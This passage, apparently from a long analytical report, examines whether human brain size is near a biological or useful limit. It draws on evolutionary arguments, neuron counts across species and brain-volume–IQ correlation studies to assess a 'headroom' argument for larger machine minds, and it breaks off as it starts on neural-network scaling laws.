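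This dispute is about newborns, but adult brains could still be larger if they grew for longer after birth. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that longer growth would ease the limits set by both the pelvis and the mother's energy supply, but that delayed maturity was vastly riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now. The risks of a long childhood may therefore better explain why adult brains did not get larger than any limit at birth does, though they have had much less attention in this dispute.

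### Neanderthals and the missing pressure

Yudkowsky doubts that heads are at their limit partly because mothers survive bearing large-headed babies, but Grunstra and colleagues describe a model that weakens this reason. In the model, a slightly narrower birth canal has small, steady benefits, such as fewer prolapses, until it becomes too narrow for the baby, which is disastrous. Because people vary, selection settles on an average just short of the dangerous point, and a few births still go wrong. Most mothers then have some room to spare, even for a baby with a large head, although the danger of a canal that is too narrow still keeps the average where it is. They acknowledge that this explanation comes from a model, not direct observation.

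Neanderthals are stronger evidence that our brains stopped short of the maximum. *The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson, 2016) gives their average brain volume as 1,435 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for ours. They probably faced a similar conflict between the size of a baby's head and the width of its mother's pelvis. So bodies much like ours could bear and feed children whose brains grew about 10 percent larger. Neanderthals were more heavily built than we are, and some of the extra volume may have served the larger body. It still seems unlikely that our brains are as large as a human-like body could support.

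Yudkowsky concludes that very recent human evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains in themselves. He thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off so far that improvements in the brain's efficiency now reduce its total energy use. In that case brains could shrink while people stayed as clever as before or became cleverer. If human brains have become smaller over the past few thousand years, we can't tell from skulls alone which of these happened.

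This is a problem for premise 1, because if a biological limit were holding brain size down, selection should still have favored larger brains. Whether it is also a problem for machines depends on why selection for size was weak. A larger brain leads to more offspring only if size increases ability and ability increases offspring, and either link could have failed. Yudkowsky's example of the second link failing is the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many people consider the cleverest person of his century and who had one child. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s that found lower fertility among people with higher IQs in many modern societies. If ability stopped increasing offspring, that is no evidence against larger machine minds, since people don't build machines to reproduce. If size stopped increasing ability, the case for larger machines is much weaker. Yudkowsky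 admits that the evidence on head size does not show which link failed.

The link between ability and offspring may also have depended on circumstances peculiar to humans. Nelson discusses a model by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd in which helpless babies need intelligent parents, intelligent parents need large brains, and large brains require earlier birth, which makes babies more helpless still. This cycle can keep enlarging brains, but it can also run the other way, towards smaller brains and longer pregnancies. Nelson placed *Sahelanthropus*, a possible ancestor from about seven million years ago, in the model with a brain of 365 cubic centimetres and an assumed pregnancy of 34 weeks. It was about equally likely to go in either direction, and the small-brained outcome had the higher peak fitness. Piantadosi and Kidd claim only to have shown that runaway selection is "logically possible".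 If something like this happened, the toy model is too simple. It has a single best brain size, while theirs has two stable outcomes, so how large our brains became would depend partly on where our ancestors started.

### Whether there was time to reach a balance

The account of costs and benefits also assumes that selection has had time to finish. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population, while one that raises it by 10 percent needs only 92 generations. Small improvements to the brain could therefore have been spreading for most of our species' history without becoming universal. In that case, the present size of the human brain would be a stage in a process that selection has not finished.

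Genetic evidence of recent selection has not settled the question. Bostrom and Sandberg cite findings that new variants of genes involved in brain development arose within the past 37,000 years and the past 5,800 years and came under strong positive selection. Nelson cites a study that detected no link between intelligence and two such genes, ASPM and microcephalin. He adds that genes can also change quickly when selection on them relaxes, so fast change alone does not show improvement.

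Bostrom and Sandberg also cite a very small estimate, 0.0004 per generation, for the strength of selection on brain weight over the longer period of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. They conclude that trade-offs limited brain size even while it was growing fast. But selection would also have been weak if extra brain tissue had brought only a small benefit, so the estimate doesn't show that the drawbacks were large.

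### The evolutionary optimality challenge

When someone proposes an improvement to human beings, Bostrom and Sandberg ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. The idea is that an improvement tends to have hidden drawbacks if no one can explain why we didn't evolve it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) presents it as a practical test for medical interventions. It also applies to the headroom argument, because anyone who says that much greater intelligence is possible and valuable should be able to explain why we don't have it.

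One acceptable answer is that conditions have changed. Food was scarce for our ancestors, and nobody could perform a caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg think that a safe way to increase brain growth in the womb, or to prolong it slightly in infancy, would pass the test, because the extra calories it requires, which once outweighed its benefits, are now easy to get. This argument applies premise 1 to people, and it is only as strong as the evidence that calories and birth limited brain size.

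Another answer is that people want different things from what selection favours. Contraception is a plain example, since people value it but selection would not favour it. Mathematics is more relevant here. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and writing is a few thousand years old. Selection had little opportunity to improve the abilities that science and engineering now depend on, so it would be surprising if human brains were anywhere near the best possible at them. This answer works even if premise 1 is false. It requires only that past generations gained few extra children from being good at mathematics. People who build a machine to prove theorems want it to be good at mathematics whether or not that ability ever helped anyone to reproduce.

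The third answer is that evolution lacked the means. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that any organism could have evolved high-performance silicon chips to assist its neurons, however useful they would have been. They warn against relying on this answer too readily, because living things often do with primitive materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones. A lack of materials also explains only the absence of chips, not why no animal has a better brain made of neurons.

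Evolution can also get stuck short of the best design. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix, which easily becomes infected, and a smaller appendix becomes infected more often. Selection therefore can't remove it gradually, although people might be better off without one. Better brain designs could be out of reach for a similar reason, because every series of small changes leading to them passes through worse designs.

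Some evidence counts against the idea that evolution stopped well short of the maximum. According to Scientific American, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. When very different animals evolve the same solution, biologists usually suspect that there is little left to improve. If so, neural circuits may already be close to the best that neurons allow, which would weaken the claim that evolution is a crude designer. But the comparison covers tasks that bees and crows share, not tasks that only humans attempt or circuits built from something other than neurons.

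### Trade-offs within the mind

Greater mental ability can have drawbacks besides using more energy. A mind performs worse if it gives up on a problem too soon or persists with it too long, so a drug that strengthens concentration can impair some people's performance. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people today are too easily distracted because our ancestors had to notice predators at the edge of their vision and had little use for shutting out everything else.

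Improving one ability can also weaken another. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who was poor at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. When selection has balanced two abilities against each other, improving one further should weaken the other enough to lower fitness overall, since otherwise selection would already have shifted the balance.

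These trade-offs are a better objection to premise 2 than to premise 1, because a machine without a body still faces them. Any system with limited attention has to divide it. But the balance that selection produced was right only for the lives our ancestors led and for a brain of a fixed size. A designer can choose a different balance, run several machines with different balances, or add hardware so that both abilities improve at once. So the trade-offs give a reason to doubt that one balance could be best for everything, but they don't place an upper limit near the human level.

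### Humans as the first to qualify

Another argument, based on timing, doesn't depend on what limited the brain. Culture changes much faster than genes do, so a species that becomes able to build a technological civilisation should build one before selection has made it much cleverer. Humans were the first species on Earth to do so, which suggests that we are close to the least intelligent species that could have managed it. If so, there is no reason to expect human intelligence to be near the maximum. One weakness is that hunter-gatherers lived for at least 200,000 years before anyone invented writing, so our species did not start promptly. The argument also doesn't show how far we are from the maximum, because a species could be barely clever enough to build a civilisation whether the most intelligent possible mind is slightly or vastly above it.

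## What larger brains bring across species

Species with larger brains handle complex information better on average, according to *Aging*, a paper on elephants. But whales and elephants have the largest brains, and neither has rivalled humans. Mammal brains range from less than a gram to nearly eight kilograms, so comparing species is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of brain size. It is a poor experiment because species' brains also differ in design, and no common scale of ability covers both a whale and a monkey. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against describing even large-brained primates such as humans as uniformly "more intelligent" than other animals.

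### Counting neurons

Brain mass is a crude measure of size because a kilogram of brain can hold very different numbers of neurons. Many neuron counts come from Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators, who break down brain tissue in detergent to make an even suspension of cell nuclei. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, use an antibody to find what share came from neurons, and scale the result up to the whole brain.

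Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, used this method on one adult African elephant. They found 257 billion neurons, three times the 86 billion in an average human brain. But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that researchers associate with higher mental abilities, weighed twice as much as a human's but held only a third as many neurons.

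Human neuron counts are uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion for the whole brain, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest is nearly twice the elephant's cortical count.

The chimpanzee's total in the table is an estimate from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Most of the other figures come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), in which Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues counted a whale's neurons with the detergent method and compiled results for other species.

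| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | – | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1.46 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.1–4.6 kg | – | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
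| Blue whale | 6.8 kg | – | 5.1 billion (predicted from brain mass) |

Mass and neuron number give such different rankings because primates pack their neurons more tightly. In primates, the mass of the cortex rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.09. In other mammals the power is about 1.58, because their neurons get bigger as they become more numerous. A cortex with ten times the neurons weighs about 12 times as much in primates and about 38 times as much in other mammals. A primate cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would hold about 36 billion neurons.

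According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and only that number is remarkable. The paper suggests that a shortage of energy stops other primates from having more neurons than the great apes do, and that our ancestors overcame this limit. A human has about 3.3 times the brain mass of a chimpanzee and about 2.5 times the cortical neurons. If size explains why humans have greater cognitive abilities than chimpanzees, this modest increase produced a large gain. Neuron counts can't show whether size is the explanation, because two brains with the same number of neurons may be wired differently.

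### The disputed whale counts

Evidence from the long-finned pilot whale could contradict this account. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied the brains of ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They used stereology, counting cells in small frames on thin slices of tissue and scaling up by volume. They estimated that the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, holds 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the number that stereology gives for humans. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex does not explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

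Herculano-Houzel's group thinks such counts are far too high. Whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* had suggested that the hoofed mammals' scaling rule would probably apply to whales. By that rule, a pilot whale should have about 3 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the rule on a minke whale by dividing half of its cortex into 148 blocks, counting the neurons in each block and doubling the total. They found 3.2 billion neurons, close to the 3.4 billion predicted by the rule for non-primate mammals. An earlier stereological study had found 12.8 billion.

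Critics blame the earlier neuron count for pilot whales on too little sampling. That study examined only 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Sparse sampling can't be the whole explanation, because it should make estimates erratic, and all ten whales came out between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Chance errors would not shift the estimates for ten animals about tenfold in the same direction, so one of the two methods probably has a systematic fault.

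The detergent method could have undercounted if its antibody fails to mark many whale neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues answer that their count of the other cells in the cortex agrees well with the stereological one. But mistaking 9.6 billion neurons for other cells would have raised their count of 133 billion other cells by only about 7 percent, too little to notice. The low count is still more likely to be right, because it matched a rule the group had derived from other animals. However, it comes from a single whale, and the pilot whale's 3 billion is only a prediction.

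### Neuron counts as a measure of ability

Herculano-Houzel hypothesises that the number of neurons in the cortex best predicts a species' mental abilities. Elephants and great apes, which cooperate and recognise themselves in mirrors, have 5 to 9 billion cortical neurons, more than macaques and baboons but fewer than humans.

Researchers settled on counting cortical neurons after several other measures had failed to match the abilities they observed. Total brain mass, the mass of the cortex and its degree of folding all put some other species ahead of humans. The encephalization quotient, which compares a brain's mass with the mass expected for the animal's body, puts humans first. But it ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, which behave more flexibly, and gives an elephant about the same score as a squirrel. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had themselves proposed counting the neurons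 of the cortex and cerebellum together. An elephant has three times as many of these as a human, and the group now relies on the cortex alone. They plausibly argue that the elephant may need its extra cerebellar neurons to control its trunk. Still, if researchers chose a measure partly because it puts humans first, that ranking is weak evidence for the measure.

Birds make comparisons between distant species harder still. The minke whale ranks level with macaws, parrots that weigh about a kilogram. Magpies, which are in the crow family, have shown self-recognition, like great apes and elephants. Mortensen and colleagues think that different groups of animals evolved such abilities separately, and that comparing neuron numbers across those groups has limited value.

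Comparisons within one group are more useful, because its members' brains are more alike in design. Among primates, cortical neuron counts rise with mental ability, from 1.7 billion in the rhesus monkey to 16.3 billion in humans. This is reasonable evidence that returns to size stay positive up to the human level. It doesn't show how those returns change with size, because nobody can quantify how much cleverer a chimpanzee is than a monkey. Returns could shrink quickly throughout this range and still produce the same ranking.

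### The objection from whales and elephants

Some critics of the headroom argument think whales and elephants show that larger brains eventually stop bringing benefits. Birth does not limit a blue whale's brain size as it does a human's. The whale's brain is less than a hundredth of 1 percent of a 100-tonne body, so it could support trillions of neurons with little extra burden. Yet whales and elephants have roughly as many neurons as humans, on the order of 100 billion, and Neanderthal brains stopped at a similar size. If separate lineages with such different bodies all stopped near the same number, the critics argue, more neurons would probably add very little. They suggest that signals may take too long to cross a larger brain, or that a body with one set of senses and limbs can't use more thinking, and they attribute the human lead to culture.

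The coincidence is weaker than it looks. The three counted totals (57 billion neurons in the whale, 86 billion in the human and 257 billion in the elephant) differ by a factor of more than four, and over 90 percent of the whale's and elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. The elephant has fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee, and so do whales if the low counts are right. On those counts, neither animal reaches the human number of cortical neurons, so they can't show what happens beyond it.

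This reply depends on whether the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, which is disputed. If it does, an animal with twice the human number has shown no sign of superhuman ability, which would be strong evidence that more neurons alone do little to increase intelligence. The evidence would not be conclusive, because whale neurons may process less information than human ones. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched input fibres than a giraffe's, and fewer of the small spines that receive signals.

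Whales have a low density of neurons, which makes a high count harder to reach. By the non-primate rule, a minke whale would need a cortex of about 27 kilograms to match the human number. Low density also means signals have further to travel. Elephants have about 10,800 neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex, compared with about 80,000 in humans, so the same number of neurons spreads over seven times the area. Large nerve cells and slow fibres are biological, so these handicaps don't carry over directly to machines.

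A blue whale could easily carry a 27-kilogram cortex, but evolution never produced one. The most likely explanation is that a cleverer whale would not have left many more offspring. Whales have no hands, so a whale that thought of a better tool could hardly make one. One hypothesis is that whale brains grew large to produce heat, not to think, since an animal loses heat about 90 times faster in water than in air. All of the minke whale's cortical neurons contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with about 35 percent in related land mammals. Other researchers think whales' complex social lives drove the growth.

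So the objection is a problem for premise 1, though it doesn't show that extra cortical neurons stop adding ability. Whales had plenty of energy and weren't constrained by a human pelvis, yet their brains still stopped growing. Something other than the usual biological limits must have stopped them, and the same might be true of humans.

### The growth of our ancestors' brains

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from our own lineage. He argues that if the returns to brain size had been sharply diminishing, better algorithms would have led to smaller brains. Our ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold, so he infers that extra size was still worth having.

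He uses hot dogs to show how a brain could become more efficient and still not be worth enlarging. Each meal needs a bun and a sausage. Every bun takes one unit of effort, while the first sausage takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the sausages. If buns took no effort, 54 units still wouldn't be enough for ten meals, because ten sausages take 55. Similarly, if one part of a brain is very hard to enlarge, improving the other parts would save energy without making further growth worthwhile.

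The toy model of brain size, in which selection maximises b × A(N) − c × N, provides a check on the inference. Suppose better algorithms let each unit of tissue do the work of four, so that ability becomes A(4N). The table compares this with a fall in c, the fitness penalty for each unit of size, to a quarter of its value, as might happen if food became easier to get.

| How ability depends on size | Best size after a fourfold gain in efficiency | Best size after the cost of size falls to a quarter |
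|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of size | Unchanged | 4 times the old size |
| Square root of size | 4 times the old size | 16 times the old size |
| Levels off below a ceiling | Half the old size | Twice the old size |

If more efficient algorithms were the only change, growing brains would mean that returns to size were better than logarithmic. This would be a stronger result than Yudkowsky claims, since he says we learn "very little quantitatively" from the growth. But brains also grow in every row of the table when they become easier to sustain, so the inference fails if easier access to energy caused the growth. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors escaped an energy limit. Brains would also grow if ability became more valuable, for example because language let people do more with the same amount of thought. We can measure brain size from skulls, but we can't tell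 from them which of these changes caused the growth.

Even if the inference is right, the returns it describes are in offspring. Someone only slightly better than their rivals at winning allies or finding food may leave many more descendants, so evolution could favour a much larger brain for a small gain in ability. The evidence also comes from a single lineage, which we study because it produced us. Yudkowsky lists this bias among the things a careful estimate would have to correct. Generalising to other species is also risky. If whales' brains grew to produce heat, for example, the same reasoning would lead us to wrongly attribute that growth to the value of thinking.

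The range of sizes is also narrow. A human brain has only about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's, so even a perfect account of that growth would be little help in understanding a network with a hundred times as many parameters as an existing one. Yudkowsky nevertheless considers the growth consistent with a future in which a machine makes large gains by acquiring existing computers, without waiting for new kinds of chip.

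His remarks on how size affects design may be more useful for understanding machines. He compares extra hardware to the size of a company. Paying a million dollars to make every process 1 percent better is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million and a great one for a company worth a billion. In evolution, a mutation that brings half the advantage takes twice as long to spread and is half as likely to spread at all. If our ancestors had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, better algorithms would have helped them so little that many might never have evolved. Larger size could therefore lead to better designs even if enlarging a fixed design helped little. Because of this effect, he suggests that extra hardware alone could set off rapid self-improvement, though he sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

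## Brain volume and test scores among humans

Comparing people isolates the effect of brain size better than comparing species does, because human brains share one basic layout but vary a good deal in volume. Researchers scan people's heads, give them intelligence tests, and measure how much better those with larger brains score. Wiring differs from person to person, so the design is only roughly fixed, but this is the nearest thing to a direct measure of how much brains gain from being larger.

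### How strong the link is

Researchers express the link as a correlation, which is 0 if volume doesn't help predict scores and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. The first MRI study of the link, in 1991, scanned 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that estimates have fallen as samples have grown. Analyses that pooled existing studies found correlations of 0.37 among 858 people in 2003 and 0.24 among about 8,000 people in 2015.

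A widely cited analysis by McDaniel (2005), published between those two, covered 1,530 people. Nave and colleagues give its correlation as 0.29, but Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) give it as 0.33 in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. The higher figure probably includes a correction for samples with too few very high or very low scorers, a shortage that makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

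The 2015 estimate comes from *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, by Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues. They included patients as well as healthy people, and asked researchers for unpublished results. The correlation averaged 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish strong correlations.

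Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, reanalysed some of the same data and argued for a much higher correlation, about 0.40. They kept only studies of healthy people and grouped the studies by the quality of the intelligence test. The correlation was 0.23 with fair tests, 0.32 with good ones and 0.39 with excellent ones. This pattern is expected, because poorer tests contain more chance error, which hides part of any real link. But the figure for excellent tests comes from only 565 people, and Gignac and Bates left out the unpublished studies in which the correlation was weakest.

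Pietschnig and colleagues revisited the question in 2022 with 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. They analyzed the data in 432 reasonable ways, varying which people and tests they included and how they combined the results. The estimated correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or lower. Their overall estimate was again 0.24.

Nave and colleagues avoided selective publication by registering their analysis plan in advance. They used scans of 13,608 people over 40 from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and a 13-question reasoning test with a two-minute limit. After allowing for age, sex, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test score. The test is so short that people's scores on different occasions correlate at only 0.60 to 0.69, and correcting for this raises the estimate to as much as 0.25. *Genetic variation,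 brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, reports a higher correlation of 0.276 for a broader measure of ability in 18,426 UK Biobank participants.

Much of the recent evidence comes from one database, UK Biobank. In *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) related general ability to the shape of the cortex at 298,790 points in 38,379 people, all but about 1,600 of them UK Biobank participants. The strongest association at any point was 0.17, weaker than the association for the whole brain. UK Biobank's volunteers are better off than the average Briton and nearly all of European descent, so studies that use them share any bias this causes.

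A true correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 fits most of these results. Yudkowsky's figure of 0.3 is at the top of that range.

### What comparing siblings rules out

A correlation of this size could exist even if brain volume had no effect on ability. Children who eat well and stay healthy may grow larger brains and also do better in tests. Ancestry could also produce a correlation if one group of families has slightly larger heads and lives near better schools. Nave and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and neighbourhood poverty, and the correlation barely changed, but no one can identify and measure every difference between families.

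Comparing siblings removes most of these differences, because siblings usually share their parents, home, neighbourhood and family income. If the link arose only because rich families had both bigger brains and better schools, the sibling with the larger brain would not tend to score higher. Early studies found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect a weak link.

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people with brain scans, it found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Nave and colleagues compared unrelated people and found a corrected correlation of 0.25. Perhaps a quarter of the link therefore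 comes from differences between families, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different tests.

Sibling comparisons also deal with a problem caused by how people choose partners. If clever people tended to marry people with large heads, the same families would, over generations, come to carry genes for both traits. The traits would then be correlated in the population even if neither affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits a gene for a large head is no more likely than a sibling to inherit an unrelated gene for high intelligence. Lee and Morris (2025) argue that the correlation within families therefore rules this explanation out.

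Siblings can still differ in birthweight, illness or nutrition in the womb, and any of these might affect both brain size and test scores. Intelligence might also affect brain size, if people who think more develop larger brains. Comparing siblings can't exclude either possibility, so researchers have turned to genes.

### Evidence from genes

Geneticists search for common variants, places where people's DNA differs, that are associated with a slightly larger brain or a slightly higher test score. If a larger brain makes people more intelligent, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise scores a little. A variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by changing how synapses adjust.

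Lee and Morris describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 most strongly linked to IQ, only 151 affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with about 122 expected by chance. Lee and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry between brain size and years of education. A statistical method for judging which trait drives the other gave a score of 0.72 in favour of brain size, on a scale where 1 means that the genetic link is entirely causal. Lee is an author of both papers, so he is partly assessing his own work in the review.

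Lee and Morris call the link "probably causal", but they also report that the perfect match weakened when larger studies found more variants for brain size. They explain this by proposing that volume stands in for another factor, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions, so some variants would enlarge the brain without increasing that factor much.

Two other studies from 2025 used Mendelian randomisation, which treats the random inheritance of genes as a natural experiment. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* found that greater brain volume raised cognitive ability, but the estimated size of the effect varied between genetic variants by more than chance would explain. The preprint *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) found that the surface area of the cortex and intelligence each affected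 the other. The estimated effect of area on intelligence was 0.13 and the effect of intelligence on area was 0.31, though the second estimate was much less certain, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.49.

Intelligence might affect the size of the cortex, since brains change with use. But the method can also wrongly indicate that one trait causes the other when a gene affects both separately. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that brain size has some effect on ability, but how much of the correlation this effect explains remains uncertain.

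### From correlation to slope

To work out from a correlation how many IQ points a given amount of brain tissue brings, one needs to know how much people vary in each trait. The usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, and about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Test makers set the standard deviation of IQ at 15 points. If the correlation is 0.24, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average.

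The standard deviation of brain volume seems to be about 10 percent of the average. The results of Nave and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 140 cubic centimetres, which is 9 to 11 percent of a brain of 1,300 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chou and colleagues report standard deviations of 9.4 percent for the surface area of the cortex and about 4 percent for its thickness. Because area and thickness are almost unrelated, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 10 percent for the volume of the cortex. Within each sex, the standard deviation of area is about 8 percent. If the same were true of brain volume, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that a brain 10 percent larger corresponds to a score 4.5 points higher, not 3.6.

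Nave and colleagues also found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with test scores 0.14 standard deviations higher, or 2.1 IQ points, and with about 0.4 more years of schooling. Grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons and most of their connections, accounted for most of the link.

Extending the slope to a brain of twice the size requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. If each 10 percent increase brings the same number of points, as in the logarithmic case of the toy model of brain size, a doubling takes 7.3 steps, because 1.1 to the power 7.3 is about 2. At a correlation of 0.24, that gives 26 points. If each extra cubic centimetre brings the same number of points, a doubling equals ten steps of the original size, or 36 points at the same correlation.

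| Correlation | Source of the figure | IQ points for a brain 10 percent larger | Doubling, if each 10 percent step adds the same | Doubling, if each cubic centimetre adds the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest estimate, Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) | 1.5 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues | 2.9 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.24 | Main estimate, Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) | 3.6 | 26 | 36 |
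| 0.33 | McDaniel | 5.0 | 36 | 50 |
| 0.40 | Gignac and Bates | 6.0 | 44 | 60 |

These figures all assume that the whole correlation is causal. If health or nutrition confounds it, the true slope is shallower than estimated. Random errors in the scans and tests, however, make the slope look shallower than it is.

### Why the slope can't be extended far

Nobody has a brain twice the average size. The standard deviation is 10 percent, so about 95 percent of people have brains between 80 and 120 percent of the average, and a doubled brain would be ten standard deviations above it. The data can't distinguish between the table's two columns for a doubling, because even at 20 percent above the average the two curves differ by only 0.3 points, which is far too little to detect.

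Nave and colleagues also say that the relationship seems to weaken or disappear at the extremes of brain volume and test score. The upper extreme matters most here, because the argument about machines concerns what happens beyond the largest human brains. But few people have very large brains, so the estimate there is unreliable, and some of those brains may be large because of a disorder. The finding is a reason to distrust extrapolation beyond the human range, but only weak evidence that greater size stops raising scores.

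Another problem is that an IQ point is not a fixed amount of ability the way a centimetre is a fixed amount of length. Test makers build the scale by ranking people and spreading the ranks along a bell curve. A gain of 26 points would move the average person into about the top 4 percent. The scale has almost no meaning beyond the human range. An IQ of 200 would be a rank of about one in 76 billion, and there are not that many people to rank. Extending the logarithmic slope to a brain 100 times larger gives a gain of about 174 points, which does not correspond to any measurable ability.

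Men and women differ in average brain volume without a matching difference in ability. In the sample used by Chou and colleagues, men's cortical surface area was about 11 percent greater on average than women's. A slope of 3.6 points per 10 percent would predict a gap of nearly 4 points, but men scored only about 1.8 points higher on the short reasoning test, and the 2021 review reports very small or no sex differences in average intelligence. The review attributes this to other features of the brain's structure and connections that make up for the difference in size. Women have a slightly thicker cortex, for example. So brain design varies somewhat even among humans, and some of the apparent benefit of size may depend on features that vary with it.

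The slope can also be tested by extending it downwards. A human brain is heavier than a chimpanzee's by about 12 steps of 10 percent. On the logarithmic slope, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ of about 56. Many people with IQs in the fifties talk, read simple text and hold jobs, and no chimpanzee does any of these things. Either the slope is much steeper at smaller sizes, or most of the difference between the species comes from brain design, as Yudkowsky thinks.

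### Two readings of a weak correlation

People who expect size to matter emphasise that the link between brain volume and test scores has remained after every control tried so far. Lee and Morris know of no other bodily measurement that correlates as highly with IQ as brain size does. Lee and colleagues suggest that natural selection for intelligence may explain why our ancestors' brains grew so much.

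Sceptics point out that brain size accounts for little of the variation in test scores. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one trait that is associated with the other, so correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 correspond to about 4 and 6 percent. Nave and colleagues put the share at only 2 percent after allowing for traits, such as height, that overlap with brain size. Philipp Koellinger, a co-author of the study, told Penn Today that other factors account for the remaining 98 percent. If the correlation is 0.24, brain size accounts on average for about 0.9 points of the gap between two people 15 IQ points apart.

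Brain volume explains only a small share of the variation in test scores, which is a good reason not to judge anyone's intelligence by the size of their head. It is a weaker objection to the argument about machines, because the share depends on how much brain size varies among people. If everyone had a brain of exactly the same size, size would explain none of the variation in scores, yet doubling it might still have a large effect. Human brains vary by only about 10 percent, while developers can make one network 100 times larger than another. Premise 3 therefore depends on the slope, which is how much scores change with brain size.

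The slope of the relationship between brain volume and test scores does not strongly support the argument either. Taken at face value, it implies that doubling an average person's brain volume would make them cleverer than about 24 people in 25, which is well short of superintelligence. Each further doubling would add about as much ability as the last but take twice as much extra tissue. If volume is only a rough proxy for the number of neurons in the regions that matter, adding neurons there could increase ability more than these studies suggest, and a machine's designer could add units where they help.

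## The power law linking network size and prediction error

Nobody can grow a human brain to ten times its normal size and test it, but developers train artificial networks that share one design and differ in size, then measure how well each one performs. These networks span a millionfold range of sizes, whereas most human brains are within 20 percent of the average. Performance improves throughout the millionfold range, but each further improvement requires a much larger increase in size than the last. Critics of the headroom argument have no better numerical evidence for diminishing returns than these measurements.

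### Prediction error and power laws

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error, or loss. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 1/p. The loss is 0.69 if p was one in two and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over millions of tokens. A model with an average loss of 3 does as well as one that always gives the right token a probability of about one in 20, and a loss of 2 corresponds to about one in 7.

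A power law is a formula in which one quantity depends on another raised to a fixed power. For loss L and size N, it is

L = A × N^(−α)

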